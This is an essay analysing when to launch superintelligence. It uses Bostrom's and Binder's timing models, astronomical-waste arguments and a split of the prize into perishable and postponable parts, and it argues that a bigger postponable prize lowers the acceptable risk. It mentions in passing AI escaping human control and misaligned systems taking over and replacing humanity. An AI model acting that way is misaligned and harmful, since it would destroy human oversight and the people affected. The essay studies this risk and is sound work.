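# Why a larger but postponable AI prize can argue for more caution

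## The prize, the catastrophe and the choice between now, later and never

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. It might cure most diseases, slow or reverse ageing and make the world far richer. It might also escape human control and kill everyone, or leave humanity with no say in its own future. In a small literature, philosophers and economists treat the decision to build it as a problem of timing. They ask how soon humanity should go ahead if there is some chance of disaster and safety research may shrink that chance.

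A bigger reward from AI can arguably justify a smaller gamble. If the reward would still be there after some years of waiting, and a disaster would destroy it for ever, then the more it is worth, the more there is to gain from waiting for better odds. This sounds paradoxical because a bigger reward usually justifies a bigger gamble. Somebody who would refuse a one-in-ten chance of death in exchange for a holiday might well accept it in exchange for a cure, and people who expect a great deal from AI often want it soon for what seems to be the same reason. The difference is that in this case the alternative to gambling now is getting the reward later, rather than never.

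The question is practical in late 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

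### What is at stake, and for whom

The launch is the moment a transformative AI system goes into full use. Real deployment would be gradual, so a single date is a simplification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the same simplification in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arguing that the structure of the problem should carry over to messier cases. The prize is everything good that would follow if the launch succeeded. The catastrophe probability, p, is the chance that a launch at a given date destroys the prize for ever. A failed launch that left humanity able to try again ten years later would be bad, but only a permanent loss, such as extinction, counts as a catastrophe here.

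Waiting has dangers of its own. Background risk is the yearly chance of losing the long-run future to something other than the AI launch, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. People also keep dying of ordinary causes during the wait. Bostrom puts the toll at 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year.

How much those deaths matter depends on whose welfare counts. A person-affecting view counts only benefits and harms to people who exist now or will exist anyway. The prize is then mostly longer and better lives for people alive today, and some of them die before receiving it with each year of delay. An impersonal view counts the value of all possible future lives. Most of the prize then lies in generations not yet born, and extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. People who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about whether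 a given launch date is overdue or reckless.

"Caution" can mean a later launch, a lower probability of catastrophe at launch (p), or more spending on safety, and these don't always go together. A ban that also stopped safety research would postpone the launch but leave p unchanged. A crash programme that cut p from 20 to 5 percent in two years, instead of the thirteen or so needed if p fell by 10 percent a year, could make the launch both earlier and safer. A company can double its safety budget while its systems grow more dangerous faster than its researchers can cope, which is roughly the worry behind Amodei's call for slower progress on top of investment in risk prevention. A bigger prize is primarily an argument for a lower p. It supports a later launch only where time, and the work that people do in that time, lowers p.

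The last term is acceptable risk, which is the highest probability of catastrophe at which launching now is better than the alternative considered. It depends heavily on which alternative that is.

### If the alternative is never

Suppose there are only two options, to launch today or never to launch. Call the value of life without AI S and the value of life after a successful launch V, and count a catastrophe as zero. Launching gives V with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is (1 − p)V. Never launching gives S. Launching is therefore better when

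(1 − p)V > S, or equivalently p < 1 − S/V.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the acceptable risk in this now-or-never choice. It is 50 percent if success would make life twice as valuable, 90 percent if ten times, and 99 percent if a hundred times. As V grows, the acceptable risk approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. This matches the ordinary intuition that a larger prize justifies a larger gamble, which is correct when the only options are now and never.

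Bostrom estimates the acceptable risk from a person-affecting view. He takes the average person's remaining life expectancy without superintelligence to be 40 years, rounding the difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People could then expect to live roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400, more years, which makes the acceptable risk 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself proved hard to treat, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

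A better quality of life raises these figures further. Bostrom's general condition is p < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the corresponding weights for how good a year of life is. This is the same formula as before, because life expectancy at a constant death rate is one divided by the rate, so S is q₀/m₀ and V is q₁/m₁.

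| Life expectancy after success | Acceptable risk, same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The 97 percent figure assumes that 1,400 years are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom himself observes that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip that might double their remaining years. But with the degree of diminishing returns he takes from health economics (a curvature parameter of 0.26), the acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice only falls to about 93 percent, because the prize is so much larger than the status quo that mild risk aversion makes little difference.

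Changing whose welfare counts affects the acceptable risk much more. On an impersonal view, S includes whatever long-run future humanity would have without AI. If that future were nine-tenths as good as the one with AI, the acceptable risk would be 10 percent. If background risk were certain to destroy a civilisation without AI before it developed very far, S would be small and the acceptable risk would rise sharply again. The 97 percent result therefore applies to people now alive, and to a comparison with a world that never gets superintelligence. Bostrom says openly that he considers only people now alive, and he leaves the impersonal analysis for other work.

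### Roulette or surgery

Critics of the AI race have compared it to Russian roulette. In 2023, the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote that even "safer AI" would mean playing Russian roulette with humanity, "with a live round in almost every chamber", and that there was no hurry to develop superintelligence. In February 2026, Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, condemned governments for letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (quoted in Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

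A Russian roulette player is healthy before pulling the trigger and gains little by surviving. In the formula, V is barely larger than S, so the acceptable risk is close to zero. With one bullet in six chambers, the game would be worth playing only if life after surviving it were more than 1.2 times as valuable as life without playing.

Bostrom answers that humanity is not healthy. He compares it to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that accumulates. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Yudkowsky and Soares, two prominent advocates of a ban, titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone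 dies if nobody builds it.

The surgery analogy is better in at least one respect, since the status quo does kill people and an argument for delay has to count those deaths. But a surgical patient consents to the operation, and humanity has not. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and he thinks it reasonable to ask for the approval of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a step. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this guess, but it does suggest that life-years are a poor measure of what people want. The analogy also omits the loss that matters most on an impersonal view, because a patient who dies in surgery leaves behind children, friends and a functioning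 world, while a failed launch might leave nobody.

None of this is specifically about timing, though, and there the surgery analogy supports haste less than it first appears to. Heart patients seldom have to choose between an operation now and none at all. As Bostrom says, they can ask whether a more skilful surgeon will be available next year.

### If the alternative is later

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what people do, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, p. He opposes a pause. But if p can change, the now-or-never formula is not enough to decide whether to launch today, because even if it shows that launching today is better than never launching, launching some years from now may be better than both.

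The catastrophe probability is p₀ today and p₁ after a delay, and V₁ is what would then remain of the prize. Launching today is worth (1 − p₀)V, as before. Launching later is worth (1 − p₁)V₁, ignoring background risk and the ordinary years people live while they wait. S drops out because launching today is now compared with taking the same gamble later, at better odds and for a prize that may have shrunk a little, rather than with having no prize at all.

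An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Let life without AI be worth 50 units, and let the catastrophe probability today be 20 percent. Waiting seven years would halve it, which is about what a 10 percent yearly fall achieves, but would also destroy 30 units of the prize for good. Compare a prize worth 100 units with one worth 1,000:

| | Prize of 100 | Prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
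| Never launch | 50 | 50 |
| Launch today | 80 | 800 |
| Launch after seven years | 63 | 873 |
| Acceptable risk if the alternative is never | 50% | 95% |
| Acceptable risk if the alternative is a delay that halves the risk | 46% | 6% |

With the small prize, the best choice is to launch today. With the large one, it is to wait. Multiplying the prize by ten nearly doubles the acceptable risk when the alternative is never, and cuts it from 46 percent to 6 when the alternative is later. The reason is plain enough from the numbers. Ten percentage points of extra safety are worth ten units when the prize is 100 and a hundred units when it is 1,000, while the delay costs about the same in both cases. (Counting the ordinary years lived in the meantime would lower both figures in the bottom row somewhat.)

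Bostrom's own results also change when waiting is an option. A 50 percent probability of catastrophe is far below his 97 percent threshold, but if that probability falls by 10 percent a year, the best choice in his basic timing model, with the same 40 and 1,400 years, is to wait 9.4 years. He also finds that making life after AI 1,000 or 10,000 times better would favour an immediate launch little more than a modest improvement would, because past a certain point the decision depends on the chance of reaching the prize at all.

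In Bostrom's models, however, a bigger prize raises the acceptable risk up to a ceiling, then has almost no further effect, and never lowers it. The invented example behaves differently because the extra 900 units all belong to the postponable part of the prize, D, which a delay leaves almost intact. The perishable part, A, shrinks noticeably with each year of waiting. Bostrom's prize is entirely perishable because it consists of benefits to people now alive, who die at a steady rate, so a year of delay destroys the same fraction of it however large it is. If the seven-year delay in the example had destroyed 30 percent of the prize instead of 30 units, the acceptable risk would have been 46 percent at either size. A bigger prize is therefore a reason to wait only if most of the increase would survive the delay.

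## The case that most of the value survives a delay

The main argument that a very large prize would survive a delay comes from Bostrom's short 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. The paper is about how soon humanity should develop the technology to settle space, not about AI, and it mostly takes the impersonal view that his 2026 paper sets aside.

Bostrom begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost for each second that space remains unsettled. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains something like 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. A century is about 3 billion seconds, so if people live for roughly a century, on the order of 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion, potential lives are lost every second. The number is far higher if minds can run on computers. Bostrom supposes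 that a star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human mind needs about 10¹⁷, which gives 10²⁵ minds per star and a loss of around 10²⁹ lives per second.

On these figures, speed looks like the overriding moral priority. Someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live seems forced to conclude that settling space one second earlier would do more good than saving everyone now on Earth.

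Bostrom thinks reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling space sooner. Each second of delay loses an enormous amount of value only because the total is enormous, and extinction would lose all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices can realistically shift the start of settlement by years or decades. He concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

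The arithmetic is short. Let the good future last T years, all equally valuable, and end on a fixed date, so that a delay of d years costs d/T of it. Waiting is then better than going ahead today when

(1 − p₁)(T − d) > (1 − p₀)T, or equivalently d < T(p₀ − p₁)/(1 − p₁).

If T, the length of the future, is a billion years and waiting cuts the risk from 1 percent to zero, the longest worthwhile delay is 10 million years. The limit is a little longer if some risk remains afterwards, so a cut from 20 percent to 19 justifies a delay of up to 12.3 million years. As a rule of thumb, each percentage point of risk removed justifies a delay of about 1 percent of T.

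This is not yet an argument for delaying anything. Bostrom's own conclusion was that utilitarians should care about the safety of technological development rather than its pace, and safety might come from extra spending with no delay at all. Getting from there to a later AI launch takes five premises:

1. Most of the value of the prize lies in the long run.
2. A delay of some years removes only a tiny share of that value.
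3. A catastrophe removes nearly all of it.
4. Waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe.
5. Someone is able to wait.

If all five premises hold, an impersonal view favours waiting, and the case for waiting is stronger the larger the postponable part of the prize. Premises 4 and 5 depend on how safety research progresses and how rival developers behave. The other three are about where the value lies, so one can examine them without knowing about safety research or rival developers.

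### How long the future might be

Humanity could have a long future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, point out that humanity has over 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammalian species. Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, and stars will keep forming for trillions. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses a more conservative figure of 500 million years before the brightening Sun makes Earth too hot for complex life. If 10 billion people at a time lived for a century each, that period would hold 5 × 10¹⁶ lives on Earth alone, or about six million for every person alive today.

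But the value at stake depends on how long humanity will last, which may be much less than how long it could. The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed this point against people who think the risk of extinction is high. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of extinction in every century. Humanity can then expect to last about five centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would gain 20 percent of that, which is one century. If the risk were only 1 percent a century, humanity could expect to last a hundred centuries, and removing this century's risk would gain 1 percent of that, which is again one century. In this model, believing that the world is very dangerous does not make prevention more valuable, because a higher risk also means a shorter future to save.

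The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity is in a short period of high risk and will be far safer if it survives. Only a strong version of this hypothesis would restore anything like Bostrom's figures. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, the period of high risk must last fewer than 50 centuries, the risk must then fall below 1 percent a century, and each century must be more valuable than the one before. Thorstad doubts the arguments for the hypothesis. One consideration in its favour, from the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) in *The Edges of Our Universe*, is that a civilisation spread over many stars would be harder to destroy than one on a single planet.

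One needn't be confident in the hypothesis, though. A 1 percent chance of a future lasting 100 million years is enough to bring the expected length to a million. People who distrust conclusions that hang on a small chance of an enormous payoff will not like this reply, and they have a point. It turns out that for delays of a few years they can mostly do without it, as the rule of thumb shows:

| Length of the good future | Delay worth one percentage point of risk | Delay worth ten percentage points |
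|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 5 years | 50 years |
| 200,000 years | 2,000 years | 20,000 years |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 100 million years |

The top row is Thorstad's pessimistic case, which cuts Bostrom's figure by a factor of two million. Even then, a seven-year delay that halved the risk from 20 percent to 10 would easily be worth it, because it would lose about 1.4 percent of the expected future and raise the chance of getting that future by an eighth. By the formula above, this delay is worthwhile as long as the good future would last more than 63 years.

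So the astronomical numbers matter less than they seem to. They matter when a delay would reduce the risk only slightly. If a year's delay would cut the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the future has to last about 10,000 years for the delay to be worthwhile, and Thorstad's objection is then decisive unless the time of perils hypothesis is true.

### Whether it would be good, and whether the good adds up

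A long future might also be a bad one. In Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the value of the future is the average value of a year multiplied by the number of years. Ord thinks either factor could make the future a billion or more times as valuable as the present century. Either could also turn out to be low, and if the average year were worse than nothing, extinction would not be a loss.

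If the future were merely mediocre, with every year worth a hundredth of what Bostrom imagined, the losses from a year of delay and from a catastrophe would shrink by the same factor, so the balance between them would stay the same. But the long run would matter less relative to people alive now, which could make a large difference if they would lose their benefits during the wait.

It also matters why the future would be mediocre. If the cause were that the wrong values got locked in around the time of the launch, a delay spent improving those values could be worth as much as one spent preventing extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research group Forethought, criticises Maxipok, Bostrom's name for the rule of thumb that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought holds that many other interventions rival the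 reduction of existential risk in expected value, even for somebody who gives the long run great weight. This is a real objection to treating survival as the only thing worth waiting for, but it does little to weaken the case for waiting.

Value may not simply add up across people. Bostrom's calculation treats the hundred-trillionth life as worth as much as the first. Ord assumes only that we can assign a value to each time and sum those values. This assumption allows views on which extra people count for less when many others are already alive. It rules out views on which extra people count for less the more people have ever lived, and views on which value depends on the average welfare of everyone in history.

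Even these excluded views don't obviously favour haste. If value rises with the square root of the number of lives, losing one year out of a billion would lose half a billionth of the total value instead of a whole billionth, because the lost lives are the ones that add least. Extinction would still lose all future value. Someone who cares about the average quality of life across history has no direct interest in the number of lives. But if future lives would be much better than past ones, it takes a great many of them to raise the average, and a few more years of ordinary life beforehand would hardly lower it. Diminishing value does give the present generation more weight, since the first few billion lives count for far more than later ones.

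Some people will reject the sums because they hold a person-affecting view. They deny the first premise, since they think people who might never exist have no claim to the prize. Ord also says that his framework doesn't cover parts of morality unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms or unbreakable rules. Someone who thinks no government may withhold a cure from the living for the sake of people not yet born can accept every figure in this literature and still oppose delay.

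### What slips out of reach

The premise that delay loses little value has the best evidence behind it, because it rests partly on physics. The expansion of space is speeding up, so distant galaxies are continually becoming too far away for anything sent from Earth to ever reach. Ord calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach in principle, and that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year.

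| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but 55 galaxies |

In absolute terms, delay loses about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects the "grand strategy of haste" that this figure might inspire, because the relative loss is what counts. A 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 200 million galaxies, and delay alone would take about 50 million years to lose as many. By the same reasoning, Ord says that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, the speed of the spacecraft, or the quality of what people did when they arrived by one part in 5 billion.

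The proportions hardly change for any spacecraft speed between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light. They do depend on the standard cosmological model. If the expansion of space doesn't keep accelerating, these limits might not apply and somebody would have to redo the analysis. That uncertainty does little to support the case for speed, because the acceleration is what puts galaxies permanently out of reach.

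Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar rate with a much cruder argument in *Astronomical waste* (2013). He reasoned that the universe has been around for at least 10 billion years, so it would be surprising if the value available in it were now decaying by much more than one part in 10 billion a year. Ord's rate is only twice that. This argument can't rule out that the present is an unusual moment, but the slow expansion and burning down of the universe seem consistent with it.

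The EA Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, which draws on Christiano's post, compares the loss from delay with the loss from risk over a decade. Using the universe's resources ten years later might lose a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the same ten years would mean an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much. On these numbers, humanity's future in space is a poor reason to hurry.

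### Whether the end moves too

Galaxies are only raw material, however. A delay might lose a larger share of the value than of the raw material if it took away a civilisation's best years rather than average ones, or it might lose no value at all. Ord shows that the loss depends on how humanity comes to an end.

If everything in humanity's future happened one year earlier, the effect on total value would depend on whether the end came earlier too. If the end date is fixed, say because a star burns out, humanity skips one year at today's level of value and gains an extra year at the final level. Ord writes the benefit as (v_τ − v₀)δt, where v₀ is the value of a year now, v_τ is the value of a year at the end, and δt is the number of years by which everything is brought forward. If the end also comes a year earlier, perhaps because humanity eventually invents something that destroys it, there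 is no extra year, and the net effect is −v₀δt, the loss of one year like the present.

A delay reverses the effect of an advance. If the end date is fixed, a year's delay loses the difference in value between a year at the peak and a year like this one. If the end moves back with the delay, nothing is lost and we gain an ordinary year, though waiting may also expose us to another year of background risk. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that because we know so little about which case is real, the general argument for speeding up progress is much weaker than it looks. The fixed end is the less favourable case for waiting, and Bostrom's figure of 10 million years already assumes it.

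Even on unfavourable assumptions, a delay loses little value. The value lost to a delay grows with how high a level civilisation reaches but not with how long it lasts, whereas the value lost to a catastrophe grows with both. Ord calculates that if humanity would last a million years, mostly at a high, steady level, bringing progress forward by a year would be worth about as much as raising the chance of surviving near-term risks by one in a million. He thinks raising the chance of survival by that much would be far easier.

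The premise would be false if the value of each year kept growing by 2 percent until the end instead of reaching a plateau. A one-year delay would then make every later year about 2 percent worse than it would have been, so we would lose about 2 percent of the value of the whole future, however long it lasted. That loss is 100 million times Ord's figure for the galaxies.

I find no one in this literature who defends such a curve, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

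Growth of 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would multiply the value of a year by about 10⁸⁶, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰. Ord suggests that physical limits point towards growth with the cube of time, as settlers spread outwards in a sphere. Delaying a billion-year future with such growth by one year would lose about four parts in a billion of its value. That is four times the loss if each year had the same value, but still negligible next to a percentage point of risk.

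### What a catastrophe would leave behind

Extinction with nothing to follow it would remove the whole long-run future, but other catastrophes might leave some of its value. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, and some lives in one might still be worth living. If a share k of the value remains, avoiding each percentage point of risk is worth only 1 − k times as much. Ord would call an event an existential catastrophe only if at most about a tenth of the value remained, and a k of one tenth would lower Bostrom's 10 million years to 9 million.

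AI raises a harder version of the problem, because AI systems that destroyed humanity might carry on afterwards. They would probably build a civilisation of their own, which could expand across the cosmos in humanity's place. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". The essay agrees that it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but denies that it would be an astronomical catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, since intelligence from Earth would still spread through the universe.

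However intelligent the machines were, the value of their civilisation on an impersonal view would depend on whether they were conscious and whether their lives went well, and nobody knows either. Suppose their civilisation is equally likely to be as good as a human future or worthless. Then k is one half, and reducing the risk by a percentage point is worth a delay of 5 million years instead of 10 million. It would be worth less than a year only if the machines realised more than 99.99999 percent of the value humanity would have achieved. The objection has more force if the future would last only 500 years, because halving the value of a percentage point then leaves it worth two and a half years of delay.

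The objection is strongest for someone who has no idea whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one. That person might set k at 1, so that the long run drops out of the decision and only the fate of people now alive matters. But ignorance is also a reason to keep both possibilities open. If humans remain in control, they can study the question and later make room for machine successors whose lives seem worth having. A takeover by systems with unintended goals would permanently fix the outcome before anyone knew which was better.

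## Why the make-up of the prize matters more than its size

If most of the prize would survive a delay, the acceptable risk should be low. How low depends on how fast waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe and how fast it reduces the prize. Binder published the simplest model of this trade-off in 2021. Bostrom calls it minimalist and lists it among the forerunners of his own model.

Binder supposes that humanity can launch a superintelligent system whenever it likes and that there are only two possible endings. Either a launch succeeds and humanity achieves its full potential, or it goes extinct, through a failed launch or some other disaster while it waits. The only aim is to make the good ending as likely as possible, and nothing that happens before the launch counts.

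Let b be the background risk and p(t) the catastrophe probability of a launch after t years. Humanity survives a wait of t years with probability e^(−bt), so the chance of the good ending is

e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting lowers the chance of surviving until launch but, if safety research is working, raises the chance that the launch succeeds. Further waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional yearly gain in the chance of success is greater than the yearly background risk.

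Binder's example has a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and a probability of catastrophe, p, that falls by a tenth each year. If p is now 20 percent, waiting a year lowers it to 18 percent. This raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent, which is 25 times the background risk. If p is only 1 percent, waiting a year lowers it to 0.9 percent and raises the chance of success from 99 to 99.1 percent. That gain of about 0.1 percent barely exceeds the background risk, so the acceptable risk of catastrophe is about 1 percent.

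If risk falls as p(t) = p₀e^(−st), where s is the rate of safety progress, the chance of success, 1 − p, grows by sp a year, a proportional rate of sp/(1 − p). Setting this rate equal to b gives the exact acceptable risk, b/(b + s), which is 0.001/0.106, or 0.94 percent. Starting from a risk of 20 percent, humanity would wait 29 years, and the chance of the good ending would rise from 80 to 96 percent.

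The acceptable risk is sensitive to background risk. When background risk is 0.5 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 4.5 percent, and Binder was surprised at how easily the model could justify risks of a few percent. Any steady background risk eventually makes extinction certain if nobody ever launches, so launching eventually is always optimal in the model, however dangerous the system is.

People who care mainly about their own survival will accept more risk. A government that fears nuclear attack might put the yearly danger to itself at 1 percent, which raises its acceptable risk to 8.7 percent. If someone then publishes a safety technique that cuts p from 12 percent to 5 percent, this government would now launch, even though humanity as a whole should still wait. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques could sometimes increase existential risk.

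The rule compares launching now with waiting slightly longer, so it can miss a distant improvement. If researchers expected no progress for four years and then a breakthrough in the fifth that cut the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent, each of the first four years of waiting would seem pointless, even though waiting all five would clearly be right.

### Why the size of the prize drops out

Binder can find the best launch date without knowing how good the good ending would be. If that ending is worth V, launching after t years is worth V × e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t)). V multiplies the value of every launch date equally, so the best date is the same whether V is a hundred or a trillion. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that the size of the prize also cancels out for AI companies bound by a common rule, but not for companies racing each other.

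This may seem odd, because Binder's acceptable risk is so low and it is natural to put that down to the enormous value of humanity's future. But the low figure comes from the yearly loss rate, L. In Binder's model a year of delay costs 0.1 percent of the expected prize, because that is the chance that humanity doesn't live to collect it. More generally, if each year of delay destroys a fraction L of the prize for any reason at all, the acceptable risk is

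L/(L + s).

People in Bostrom's basic model die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, so L is 0.025 and the formula gives 19 percent, about twenty times Binder's figure. (Bostrom also counts the ordinary years that people live while they wait, which lowers the result to just under 19 percent.) Both calculations use the same safety progress rate, so nearly all of the gap between the figures comes from individual people dying much faster than civilisations do.

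A bigger prize is a reason for more caution if the extra value is more durable than what was there before, for more haste if it is less durable, and for neither if it is equally durable.

### Splitting the prize

To see how much this matters, suppose the perishable part A loses a fraction a of its value each year and the postponable part D loses a fraction d. Ignoring welfare before the launch for the moment, a launch after t years is worth

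(1 − p₀e^(−st)) × (Ae^(−at) + De^(−dt)).

This illustration combines only pieces that Binder and Bostrom already use, though it is not itself a published model. Here a is 2.5 percent, Bostrom's death rate, and d is 0.1 percent, Binder's background risk. The physical losses from delay, such as galaxies moving out of reach, are negligible compared with either.

At the start, waiting raises the chance of success by sp₀ a year, which is worth sp₀(A + D). It also destroys aA + dD of the prize each year. That loss only matters if the launch would have succeeded, so its expected cost is (1 − p₀)(aA + dD). Waiting a little longer is therefore better when

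sp₀(A + D) > (1 − p₀)(aA + dD).

Dividing both sides by A + D gives

p₀ > L/(L + s), where L = (aA + dD)/(A + D).

This is the same formula as before, except that L is now the average of the two loss rates, weighted by how much of the prize each part makes up. The total A + D has dropped out, and only the proportions remain. With s = 0.105, the results are as follows:

| Make-up of the prize | Yearly loss rate | Acceptable risk | Best wait if p is now 20% | Gain over launching today |
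|---|---|---|---|---|
| All perishable (D = 0) | 2.5% | 19% | 4 months | 0.02% |
| Half and half (D = A) | 1.3% | 11% | 6 years | 4% |
| Nine-tenths postponable (D = 9A) | 0.34% | 3.1% | 20 years | 15% |
| 99 percent postponable (D = 99A) | 0.12% | 1.2% | 28 years | 20% |
| All postponable (A = 0) | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 20% |

The acceptable risk falls by a factor of 20 from the top of the table to the bottom, and the size of the prize does not enter the calculation. The last column shows how much expected value increases by waiting for the best moment to launch. If the whole prize is perishable and the risk is 20 percent, launching today rather than four months from now makes little difference. If nearly all of the prize is postponable, launching today loses about a sixth of the achievable expected value.

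Waiting also changes the make-up of the prize. The perishable part shrinks faster, so what remains is more durable and the acceptable risk falls. For a prize that is half perishable and half durable today, the acceptable risk is 11 percent now and closer to 10 percent after the recommended six years. This decline doesn't lead to endless postponement here, because the actual risk falls by 10 percent a year, much faster than the acceptable risk.

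The least certain number is s. A steady 10 percent yearly fall in p for 28 years would be hard for any research field to sustain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a version of Binder and Bostrom's condition to decide when a pause is worthwhile, and stresses that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. If p fell by only 1 percent a year, the acceptable risks would be 71, 56, 25, 11 and 9 percent. These are very different from the levels under a 10 percent fall, although a more postponable prize still calls for a lower risk. If p didn't fall at all, there would be no reason to wait in any of the five cases.

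### Four ways for a prize to grow

A prize can be bigger in several ways, and they don't all point in the same direction. Start with a prize of ten units, one perishable and nine postponable, and make parts of it ten times as large:

| | Size of the prize | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original prize | 10 | 3.1% |
| Ten times the postponable part | 91 | 1.2% |
| Ten times the perishable part | 19 | 11.5% |
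| Ten times both parts | 100 | 3.1% |

When the postponable part of the prize grows, the acceptable risk falls, because there is more to protect and hardly any more to lose by waiting. That part would grow for someone who learned that Earth will stay habitable for much longer than expected, or who became convinced that future generations matter more than they had thought.

A larger perishable part raises the acceptable risk. If AI could give people now alive far longer and better lives than anyone had hoped, the loss from letting some of them die first would grow. The benefit of a safer launch would grow too, but by a smaller proportion. In this example, the perishable part was a tenth of the prize but accounted for nearly three-quarters of the loss from a year of delay.

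Adding a benefit to the prize moves the acceptable risk towards the level that benefit would justify on its own. For example, a benefit that loses 1 percent of its value a year would justify a risk of 8.7 percent. Adding it to a prize with an acceptable risk of 3.1 percent raises the acceptable risk, which is a reason to hurry, while adding it to one with an acceptable risk of 11 percent lowers the acceptable risk, which is a reason to wait. Whether a benefit counts as durable therefore depends on what else is in the prize.

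The bottom row of the table, where both parts grow together and nothing changes, assumes that welfare before the launch doesn't count. If it does count, the result depends on whether that welfare grows too. If it grows in the same proportion, so does every payoff, and the acceptable risk stays the same. A world of 16 billion people has twice as much to gain from a successful launch as a world of 8 billion, and twice as much ordinary life to lose, so both should launch on the same date.

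If only life after the launch improves, humanity should launch sooner. Bostrom has a formula for this. With S as the value of life without AI and V as the value of life after a successful launch, as in the now-or-never choice, his acceptable risk is

(1 − S/V) × L/(L + s).

The first factor is the acceptable risk when the alternative is never getting the prize, and the second is the acceptable risk when the alternative is getting it a little later and ordinary life counts for nothing. For Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 years, the factors are 97 percent and 19 percent, and their product is just under 19 percent. The ceiling on the acceptable risk in Bostrom's models is therefore L/(L + s), which he notes applies "even for an infinite prize".

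The effect is easier to see in Bostrom's results with a 3 percent discount rate. At that rate, a very long life is worth only about 1.8 times as much as an ordinary one, so S is a large share of V. Bostrom gives the first three waiting times below for a catastrophe probability that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The other figures follow from his formula.

| Quality of life after a successful launch | Acceptable risk | Best wait |
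|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 15% | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 32% | 4.1 years |
| Better without limit | 34% | 3.6 years |

The wait gets shorter because the ordinary years before the launch, which are a benefit of waiting, count for less and less compared with what comes afterwards. Someone with a pleasant life and modest hopes for AI can enjoy the wait, while someone who expects paradise will mostly see it as lost time. But even that person should wait 3.6 years in this example, because launching at a 50 percent risk leaves too high a chance of never reaching paradise.

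"The prize is ten times bigger than you think" is an argument about timing only if the speaker says which part of the prize is bigger.

### When a bigger prize does call for more caution

Making the postponable part of the prize bigger lowers the acceptable risk if waiting makes catastrophe less likely and the acceptable risk started above d/(d + s), which is 0.94 percent with the rates used here. As the postponable part grows, the acceptable risk gets closer to 0.94 percent but never falls below it, even if the future becomes a million times larger. Only lower background risk or faster safety progress could bring the acceptable risk below that level.

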